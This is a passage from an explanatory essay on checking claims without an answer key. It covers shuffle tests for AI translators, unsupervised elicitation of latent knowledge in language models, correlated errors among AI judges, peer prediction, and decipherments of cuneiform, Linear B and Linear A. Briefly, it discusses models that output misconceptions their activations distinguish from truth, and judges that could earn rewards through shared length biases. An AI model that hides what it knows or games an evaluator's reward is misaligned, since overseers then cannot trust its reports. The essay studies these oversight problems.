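The sum runs over every order π except the original, and ρ is 1 if the judge prefers the shuffled version and 0 if not. The score is 1 minus the loss. Six segments can be shuffled into 719 new orders, so Paradise and colleagues sample ten. Some judges favour whichever version comes first, so the judge sees each pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time, for a total of 20 judgements per text.

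GPT-5 served as the judge because it picked the original order of paragraphs in English Wikipedia articles 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. Fifteen language models were then tested as translators on 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little online text. For comparison, GPT-4 scored every translation against the English version of the article.

Across the 1,500 combinations of article and translator, the correlation between the two scores was 0.54. Averaging the scores for each translator raised it to 0.96, and averaging them for each language raised it to 0.86. Averaging removes much of the noise that comes from using only ten shuffles and from English articles that are not exact translations. The translators also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and models that differ so much are easier to rank than two similar ones.

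Whale communication may differ from English far more than any human language does, so Paradise and colleagues also had GPT-5 construct ten unusual languages. The correlations were 0.78 by translator and 0.94 by language. However, the translators received a full description of each language, which nobody can supply for whale communication. GPT-5 also judged the translations and was one of the translators, in addition to constructing the languages.

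If a translator's output has nothing to do with the source, its original order is no better on average than ten shuffled ones. A judge with stable preferences will therefore rank the original first of the eleven about one time in eleven, so a perfect score on a single text has a false pass rate of about 9%. Over 100 texts, such a translator would have less than a 1% chance of averaging above 0.58.

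### Perfect translators that fail and bad ones that pass

A perfect translator can still score 0.5 on the shuffle test. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows whose calls mean "I'm here. Where are you?" and "I'm hungry." These make equally good sense in any order, so the judge can only guess which order is the original. A score of 0.5 may mean that the translator is hallucinating or that the calls are simple. It therefore can't rule out a translator as a logical contradiction can, because the true translation may not depend on order.

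A bad translator can also score 1. If every segment began with a number, a translator could get the numbers right and everything else wrong, and the judge would still recognise the original order every time. Paradise and colleagues point out that anyone reading the translations would notice this. A subtler cue would be harder to spot. For example, if whales opened each exchange with one coda and closed it with another, a translator could render these as "Hello" and "Goodbye", invent the rest and score well above 0.5.

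The 9% false pass rate does not apply to translators like these, because their output depends partly on the source. Researchers could estimate their false pass rate by building translators that preserve only the position of each segment and running the same test. A real translator would need to beat those translators' scores as well as 0.5.

### Looking for consistent answers inside a model

Researchers have also used consistency to find out what a language model has learned, which may differ from what it outputs. A model may repeat a common misconception because people often write it, even if its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, distinguish true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find that distinction without using any correct answers. Their method,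 contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for each statement. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements, so that the last word alone doesn't separate them.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true, to make this loss as small as possible:

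loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. On average, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

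Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss without detecting knowledge. It can instead track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe that gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for even questions, and the reverse for odd ones, has a loss of zero.

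Requiring the two statements from each question to have opposite labels doesn't rule out any set of answers or, in Shannon's terms, any of the wrong keys. A hundred questions produce 200 statements, and there are 2^200 ways to label them true or false. The rule reduces this to 2^100, one for each possible set of answers.

A real probe can't express every such feature, so what it finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

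Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a much stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels with the highest score on:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples, and α sets its weight in the score. To score well on it, the labels have to follow a pattern that the model recognises. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight, then adds or revises one at a time and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. Wen and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels and measured their accuracy.

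| Task | Consistency search (2022 method) | Coherence maximisation | Training on benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The method was also about 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, while five human annotators averaged 60%. This is promising for scalable oversight because those annotators' labels would have been unreliable.

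*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. Many sets of labels are free of contradictions, but a model trained on vast amounts of text assigns some of them far higher probabilities than others, and these are often the accurate ones. On this account, the useful information comes from the earlier training. A model has no comparable training on whale codas, because nobody has written reliable text about what they mean.

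Even with human text, the method finds only concepts that are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used the method to label which of two poems was better. The labels were no better than chance, because nothing in the examples or the model indicated that preference.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind under harder conditions. In place of coherence maximisation, they used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly gives a model its own labels as examples. They cite Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues for the finding that its labels are about as accurate as those from coherence maximisation.

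- When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.
- When the data mixed maths with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths.

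Combining several probes, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed in practice. They could detect the failures only because they had the correct labels, which nobody would have on a task that people can't judge.

### Consistent errors

Passing a consistency check should count for more when wrong answers come from guessing than when they come from a wrong rule. Suppose a model answers ten yes-no questions and their ten negations. If it guesses every answer at random, its chance of being consistent on all ten pairs is 1 in 1,024. But if it applies a wrong rule, such as always agreeing with the most popular opinion, it will probably be consistent on all of them.

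If one in ten wrong models errs in this systematic way, the false pass rate can't fall below 10%, however many pairs the evaluator adds. The likelihood ratio from a pass is then at most 10, even if a correct model always passes. A failure is much stronger evidence. If the true answers are certain to obey the rule, a single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong.

Using more kinds of consistency checks will catch some systematic errors. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It would fail a check that the probabilities for three candidates, exactly one of whom will win, add up to 100%. They expect that passing many kinds of checks is difficult without a consistent picture of the world.

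A set of answers can be consistent and still be false. A translator that put "octopus" wherever the whales meant "squid" would produce equally coherent conversations. Raghavendra's English reading of the invented SIGIL seals gave each sign the same letter throughout, although the seals contain no English. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are perfectly consistent, so no bettor could make a guaranteed profit from them, but anyone could refute them by looking at the next day's prices.

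## Agreement between independent investigators or models

A decipherer can apply a wrong rule to every inscription without contradicting himself, but several people working independently are less likely to arrive at the same wrong rule. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society used this reasoning to test whether scholars could read Akkadian cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of ancient Assyria and Babylonia.

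### The sealed translations of 1857

The test began with William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography. Sir Henry Rawlinson, the leading authority on the script, was preparing to publish a long inscription of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser I (c. 1100 BCE). Talbot made his own translation and sent it to the society in a sealed packet before Rawlinson's appeared. In his covering letter, which the society printed in its report, *Comparative Translations* (1861), Talbot feared that if he published second, doubters would attribute any agreement to Rawlinson's "great and deserved influence".

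The society asked Rawlinson, Julius Oppert and the Irish clergyman Edward Hincks to translate the same inscription without consulting one another and send their versions under seal. In May a committee opened the packets and compared them passage by passage. Rawlinson had translated the whole text and Talbot most of it. Hincks, whose copy arrived late, had finished 28 of the 54 paragraphs, and Oppert had done 21 from an imperfect copy of his own.

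All four described the king's campaigns and his building of temples, and the numbers they gave nearly always matched. One paragraph names 39 countries, and Horace Hayman Wilson, one of the examiners, judged that the three men who translated it differed on three names at most. The translators agreed less about ordinary words. Rawlinson translated the animals the king kills in a hunting scene as wild buffaloes, Hincks translated them as elephants, and Talbot left the name untranslated.

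The examiners had no answer key, but Oracc's modern scholarly edition, *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, now provides one. The table compares it with the other translators' versions of the opening lines, which Hincks did not translate.

| Passage | Rawlinson | Talbot | Oppert | Modern edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the god Ashur gives | Sceptres and crowns | The sceptre and the crown | Sceptre and honour | Sceptre and crown |
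| What he does for kingship | Appoints it | Establishes it | "Takes off royalty" | Sustains it |
| Name of the second god | Bel | Bel | Bel-Dagon | Enlil |
| Name of the storm god | Vul | Yem | Ao | Adad |

On the first two lines, Rawlinson and Talbot agree and are close to the modern edition. The three men gave the storm god three different names, all wrong, so their disagreement was a useful warning. All three called the second god Bel, a title meaning "lord", and their agreement hid this smaller error.

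The test was persuasive because the seals ruled out copying and the text was hard to guess. As Talbot had pointed out, the inscription changes subject abruptly and is full of names and specific facts. Wilson concluded that the experiment had established the values of the signs "almost definitively", although much of the vocabulary remained uncertain.

However, the translators were not fully independent. Wilson noted that the names matched partly because the translators had adopted sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had proposed earlier. If those values had been wrong, the translators would have produced the same wrong names. They probably would not have produced the same story, because each would have had to invent a meaning for meaningless syllables, and four people are unlikely to invent the same one. Raghavendra's repeated searches of the SIGIL seals, which encode no speech, likewise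 assigned the same values to few of the signs. The matching accounts of campaigns and temples are therefore better evidence for the sign values than the matching names are.

### What an agreed answer is worth

Developers of AI systems use the same reasoning when they ask two models a question and trust the answer if both give it. Suppose each model is right on 70% of four-way multiple-choice questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of the questions and both are wrong on 9%. When both are wrong, they pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer for 3% of the questions. An answer they agree on is therefore right 49 ÷ 52, or about 94%, of the time.

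Now suppose that the two models, each right on 70% of the questions, are both wrong on the same 20% and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Both are right on 60% of the questions and they agree on a wrong answer for 12%, so an agreed answer is right 60 ÷ 72, or about 83%, of the time. If the models make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and an agreed answer is right 70% of the time, the same as either model's answer alone.

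The second model acts as a check on the first, so it has a false pass rate, the chance that it agrees when the first model is wrong.

| Errors | Agrees when the first model is right | Agrees when the first model is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 10% | 7 | 94% |
| Partly shared | 86% | 40% | 2.1 | 83% |
| All shared | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |

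Two models with error rates p1 and p2 are both wrong at a rate that depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as:

both wrong = p1p2 + ρ × √( p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2) )

The correlation is 0 when two models err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same questions. It is about 0.52 in the middle row of the table.

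Answers are less likely to match by chance when a question has many possible answers. Four translators of a long inscription, for example, would hardly ever agree by luck. But they could still agree because they share an error, however many translations are possible.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The assumption that two models pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong is realistic. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that average among 71 models on a leaderboard with four-option questions, where random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

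Later models show the same pattern. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time. Their preferences for certain answer letters would produce agreement only 27% to 38% of the time. Each comparison rests on 12 to 15 questions, so the percentages are uncertain.

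Larger panels suffer too. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges who all agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

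*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examines models that judge which of two responses is better. The table gives its results on 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
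| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the five weaker models to the six strong ones doubled the panel's effective number of judges, because weak and strong models tend to fail on different items. But a vote among the three best judges was still the most accurate. The effective number measures only how much the judges' errors overlap, so a diverse panel can still be less accurate than a smaller one.

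Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a key to yes-no questions were wrong on 4% of items, and each judge independently made mistakes on 4%, each judge would appear about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, even though their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation among their open-weight judges. This finding is less reassuring for the strongest judges, because they have few apparent errors and a faulty key could explain most of them.

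Voting among models cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 models on competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all would fail on about 2%. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 older models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on one of these all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine.

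Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, three models could each be wrong on half the questions, with zero correlation between the errors of any two. All three might be wrong together on 25% of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. But the same error rates and correlations are also possible if all three are never wrong together, with exactly two wrong on 75% of the questions and none wrong on the rest.

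### Using one model's surprise at another's answer

Comparing final answers ignores how plausible the second model found the first one's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure this directly. They run a second model on the question and the first model's answer, and record the probability it assigns to each token, a word or part of a word. For an answer of T tokens, the score is:

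cross-model perplexity = exp( −(1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(token) )

If the second model gave every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. High perplexity suggests an error. A related score, cross-model entropy, measures how uncertain the second model was at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose.

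Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on exam questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages below cover pairs in which the second model was at least five percentage points more accurate than the first.

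| Signal from the second model | MMLU | TriviaQA with a source passage | TriviaQA without one | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its reply when asked if the answer is true | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Whether its own answer matches | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Comparing answers worked best on every benchmark, by a wide margin in mathematics, but perplexity takes less computation because the second model doesn't have to generate an answer. Perplexity also detected some errors that the first model made confidently. On MMLU, its average AUROC across all pairs was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

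A more accurate second model was not always a better checker. On MMLU, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity did not depend on how much more accurate the second model was, and models of similar size from different families did well. On TriviaQA, pairs with a large gap in accuracy had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. GSM8K showed no clear trend. Gorbett and Jana suggest that checking trivia requires facts that the first model lacks, while on exam questions the two models only need to make different confident errors. They did not test a checker weaker than the model it checks, which is the position of people overseeing an AI system with more knowledge than they have.

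### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The agreement calculation requires each model's accuracy, which researchers usually measure on questions with known answers. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed in 1979 that researchers can also estimate it from the pattern of disagreements. Their example was medical records, where several clinicians may record different facts about a patient and nobody knows which is correct.

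In the simplest case, judges answer yes-no questions, and judge i is right with probability a_i whether the true answer is yes or no. If two judges err independently, the rate at which they agree satisfies:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a_1 − 1) × (2a_2 − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a_1 is judge 1's accuracy, then (2a_1 − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24, or 0.64, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so the method must also assume that the judges do better than chance.

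Dawid and Skene's full method handles several possible answers and judges who make some mistakes more often than others:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer to each question.
2. Estimate how often each judge gives each answer when the provisional answer is A, B and so on.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of every possible answer to each question.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

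In 1980 S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that doctors can estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who is sick, if they give both tests to two groups of people in which the disease is not equally common. Each group yields a table of four outcomes, three of which can vary freely, so the two groups together provide six numbers. There are also six unknowns: each test's error rate among the sick, its error rate among the healthy, and the share of sick people in each group. The method assumes that each test's error rates are the same in both groups.

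Both methods also need conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is known, one judge's mistake must not make another's more likely. Copies of a model violate this badly. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are identical and right 70% of the time, while judge 3 errs independently and is right 90% of the time. The first two always agree, and each agrees with judge 3 on 66% of questions. Solving the equations then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the two copies and 66% for judge 3.

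Kohli tried the full method on the nine-model panel. It was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On a different reasoning task, it did slightly better than the vote. *CARE* (2026) drops the independence assumption and models the shared causes of the judges' errors, such as a preference for long or formal answers. It assumes instead that its model has captured the causes that matter.

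Gorbett and colleagues' method requires no assumption about how errors arise. They give two models the same consistency check, using pairs of contradictory statements such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". One statement in each pair must be false, so if both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. The models' rate of shared errors is at least as high as the rate at which this happens.

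On three benchmarks, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but without labels the method could certify only 2% to 11% as false. It misses every case in which both models accept the false statement in a pair and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that researchers cannot use unlabelled answers to tell such a case from agreement on the truth without further assumptions about the errors.

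### Rewarding judges with peer prediction

Peer prediction uses agreement to decide what to pay people whose reports nobody can check. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 to reward honest reviews. Simply paying two reviewers whenever they agree would fail, because both could earn the full amount by calling everything good.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013, which subtracts the agreement that two judges would show on unrelated questions:

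reward = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

Suppose two judges answer yes-no questions and their reward is their rate of agreement on shared questions minus their rate of agreement on unrelated ones. If yes and no are equally often correct, two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of shared questions and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.18 on average. Two judges who always answer yes agree every time in both cases and earn nothing, because only answers that depend on the question earn a reward.

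Peer prediction can also reward agreement that doesn't depend on the truth, such as a bias towards long answers that models share. Two judges who approved every response of above-average length would agree on all shared questions and half of unrelated ones, so they would earn 0.5, nearly three times the reward for honest work. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown raised this kind of objection in 2016 and recommended checking some reports against a trusted answer.

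### When two models count as one

Identical copies of a model add almost no evidence that an answer is correct, and repeated samples from one model mostly measure its consistency. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1's answers to the science questions were wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of the samples agreed. Training a second copy from a different random starting point helps only slightly. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in this starting point, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

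Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent either. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was 0.44 between two OpenAI models but 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 15 open-weight models to classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Part of the overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, which switching families does not necessarily reduce.

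Training on the same texts probably explains some of the shared errors, but none of these studies isolates its effect. A direct test would train models on separate collections of text and compare their mistakes. Until someone does this, evaluators cannot tell how much shared training text reduces the independence of two models.

Two models can agree because both learned the same published answer. Parpola, for example, has long argued that a fish sign on the Indus seals can stand for a star, because the words for "fish" and "star" sound alike in Dravidian languages. If two language models offered this reading, they could both be repeating Parpola, so an evaluator should not count them as two independent discoveries. Talbot sealed his translation to rule out this sort of influence, but sealing doesn't help when the proposal is already in the models' training data.

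As a control, researchers could give two models the invented SIGIL seals and count how often both propose the same reading. Any agreement above chance would have to come from habits the models share. If the models agreed just as often on the Indus seals, that agreement would be no evidence that the models had read the Indus seals.

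## Predicting facts that were not used to form the claim

Nobody can adjust a reading of an ancient script to fit a tablet that is still in the ground, so the tablet can be used to test the reading once it is dug up. This test avoids a problem with comparing two language models, which may agree on a reading because both learned it from the same book. A reading of the Bronze Age script Linear B was tested this way in 1953, a year after an amateur had proposed it to the doubt of many scholars.

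### Prediction and accommodation

Suppose a researcher fits a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five adjustable numbers, to five measurements. The researcher can always make the curve pass through all five points, even if the formula is wrong, so the fit has a false pass rate of 100% and a likelihood ratio of 1. If a wrong curve would pass close to a sixth measurement only one time in fifty, and the right one always would, passing close to it has a likelihood ratio of 50.

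Philosophers call the fit to the first five points accommodation, and they have long disagreed about whether prediction is better evidence. In the 1840s William Whewell argued that successful predictions are especially strong evidence for a theory, and John Stuart Mill replied that they mainly impress the uninformed. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921 and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that whether a fact supports a hypothesis doesn't depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis.

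Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit supports Keynes's view that a fact can be evidence for a theory even if it was known first. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference of 43 arcseconds a century. Physicists treated this as strong evidence, although the fact was old, because the theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to produce it. The philosopher John Worrall concludes that a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theorist used the fact to build it.

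Peter Lipton defended prediction on practical grounds. Someone who already knows the facts may bend a theory to fit them, and outsiders can't easily see how much. Decipherment carries this risk because it involves many unrecorded choices. A prediction made in advance protects outsiders from being misled by any of these choices, provided that its author doesn't make fifty predictions and report only the one that came true.

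### How Ventris read Linear B

Arthur Evans excavated the first large group of Linear B tablets at Knossos, in Crete, in 1900. Scholars had no bilingual text and did not know the language (Peak Grizzly Publishing, *How Do You Decipher an Unknown Script?*, 2026). Alice Kober of Brooklyn College worked on the problem in the 1940s by sorting signs and words on index cards, 180,000 of them according to Long Now's *The Codes AI Can’t Crack*.

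Kober found sets of three words that began alike and ended differently, as the forms of an inflected noun do. Such sets can be used to work out which signs share a consonant or a vowel. For example, the Latin *dominus" and *domini* divide roughly into the syllables *do-mi-nu* and *do-mi-ni*. A person who couldn't read the signs, but could tell that these were two forms of one noun, could infer that the signs for *nu* and *ni* share a consonant. Other nouns with the same endings show which signs share a vowel. In 1948 Kober arranged ten signs in a grid, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, without assigning sounds to them.

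Michael Ventris, an English architect, built a much larger grid. In 1952 he guessed that certain words found only at Knossos were the names of Cretan towns. When he read one of them as *a-mi-ni-so*, for Amnisos, the port of Knossos, the grid gave the readings *ko-no-so* and *tu-ri-so* for two others, which look like Knossos and Tylissos. He could not easily adjust the reading of one name without spoiling the others, because each value he assigned to a sign also fixed the consonant of its row and the vowel of its column. The linguist Svenja Bonmann told DW that names of places, rulers or gods can make a decipherment possible without a bilingual text.

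The same values produced Greek words, such as *ko-wo* ("boy") and *to-so* ("so much"), which appears before totals. Ventris had long expected the language to be related to Etruscan, so he had not been trying to find Greek. He announced the result on BBC radio in the summer of 1952, then worked with the philologist John Chadwick on a table of values for about 65 signs.

The doubts concerned the spelling rules. Ventris held that scribes used the same signs for *r* and *l*, did not distinguish *k* from *g*, and usually left out a consonant at the end of a syllable, so *pa-te* could be *pater*, "father", or *pantes*, "all". Arthur Beattie, a professor of Greek at Edinburgh, argued in 1956 that such loose rules could turn almost anything into Greek. A longer list of Greek words would not have answered this objection, which critics later also raised against the Sanskrit reading of the Indus seals.

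### The tripod tablet

In 1952 Carl Blegen excavated more Linear B tablets at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, and he began studying them the following spring. He tried Ventris's values on one, now called PY Ta 641, which lists vessels with a small picture beside each entry.

| Signs, read with Ventris's values | Meaning in Greek | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | Two tripods | A vessel on three legs, with the numeral 2 |
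| *qe-to-ro-we* | With four "ears" (handles) | A jar with four handles |
| *ti-ri-o-we-e* and *ti-ri-jo-we* | With three ears | Jars with three handles |
| *a-no-we* | Without ears | A jar with no handles |

The grammar fits too, since the tablet has *ti-ri-po* for one tripod and *ti-ri-po-de* for two. Linguists had already worked out from related languages, such as Latin with its *quattuor*, that the Greek word for "four" once began with a *kw* sound, which explains why the tablet has *qe-to-ro* where classical Greek has *tetra-*. Blegen wrote to Ventris that "all this seems too good to be true" and asked whether coincidence was excluded.

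The one poor fit was the tablet's word for the jars, *di-pa*. Homer's word, *depas*, has a different vowel and usually means a drinking cup. Some sceptics suspected that Ventris had seen the tablet before he chose his values. This is very unlikely, because he had circulated his main values in June 1952, well before Blegen studied the tablet.

### How likely the match was by luck

We can roughly answer Blegen's question if we assume that a wrong decipherment gives each sign one of 60 syllables at random. We also count each sign only once, so the second appearance of *ti-ri* adds no evidence. Finally, we assume a generous reader who accepts 20 spellings of any suitable word for the three-legged vessel, 10 spellings of "four" and 10 of "without".

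| What has to match | Signs | Chance with random values |
|---|---|---|
| The word for the vessel on legs | *ti, ri, po* | 20 ÷ 60³, or 1 in 10,800 |
| "Four" beside four handles | *qe, to, ro* | 10 ÷ 60³, or 1 in 21,600 |
| "Without" beside no handles | *a, no* | 10 ÷ 60², or 1 in 360 |

Multiplying the three gives a probability of about 1 in 84 billion. If each of 300 newly excavated tablets had been equally likely to produce a striking match, the probability would rise to about 1 in 280 million.

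Random values are too weak a comparison, because a mistaken decipherer who had tuned the values to produce Greek would have common Greek syllables in plausible places. If tuning made each of the three matches 100 times more likely, the chance of all three would be 1 in 84,000 for a single tablet and 1 in 280 for the best of 300. A likelihood ratio of 280 would still raise the probability of a claim from 1% to about 74%, and few people in 1953 thought the odds against Ventris were as bad as 99 to 1. The largest uncertainty is the factor of 100, which is a guess.

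The calculation directly supports only the values of the eight signs in it and the identification of the language as Greek. The values of other signs gained indirect support because the grid links signs in the same row or column. They gained direct support when scholars used them to read more tablets.

### The Linear A claim of June 2026

Linear A is a Cretan script used from about 1800 to 1450 BCE. It shares some 60 syllable signs with the later Linear B, so scholars can roughly pronounce most inscriptions, but they do not know the language. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reported that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, had identified the language as an extinct Semitic one ancestral to Biblical Hebrew. The post's author discloses knowing him socially.

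Di Mino started from a prayer formula that recurs, with variations, at several Cretan sanctuaries. Its first word contains the sign \*301, which Linear B lacks. He read the sign as *na*, which gave him the Semitic root *n-w-y*, "to dwell". He then proposed readings for 40 signs, 13 of which had no accepted value, and a lexicon of 408 words. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write scripts that search the inscriptions. According to a corrected article republished by Stuff, the AI organised the texts and Di Mino himself compared them with Semitic ones.

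He chose the value *na* to produce the root, so it was fitted. The choice was also easy, because the verb's remaining signs, *wa-ja*, leave only the first consonant of the root open, and Hebrew alone has about a dozen verbs of this shape. They include verbs for hoping, commanding, desiring and joining, any of which could plausibly open a prayer. Someone assigning a value to an unknown sign can therefore give the word a devout meaning in many ways.

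Two details of the inscriptions count against the particular choice. The first, which commenters on Language Hat's *Longest Known Linear A Inscription* point out, is that some versions have *wa-e* where others have *wa-ja*, so the third consonant of the supposed root disappears. Semitic verbs with a final *y* do lose it in some forms, and Di Mino could answer with a rule stating when this happens. The second is that the formula already contains an established sign for *na*. A commenter in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage notes that duplicate signs otherwise occur only in the *p* series.

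It is harder to find anything Di Mino predicted. He says his findings give the values of five unread Linear B signs, which could be a good test because Linear B is in a known language. The strength of the test depends on whether he fixed the values before looking at the Greek words that contain the signs, and no published account gives the order. In the Hacker News thread, the AI Clambake post's author recalled that Claude had run about 100,000 simulations to check whether the insight was luck. Those simulations would be informative if each one allowed as much freedom in choosing the sign value and root as Di Mino had. The author said the blog post was the only write-up at that point.

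Cyrus Gordon had made a better-supported Semitic proposal in the 1950s. One Linear A tablet shows vessels with their names, and when the signs are given their Linear B sound values, one name reads *su-pu*, which resembles the Hebrew *sap*, "basin". Gordon had not chosen those values himself, so the match is the same kind of evidence as the tripod tablet, though much weaker. He could search several Semitic languages for a similar word, which made a chance match more likely. A language can also borrow a vessel's name along with the vessel, as English, which is not Semitic, got *carafe* from Arabic through French.

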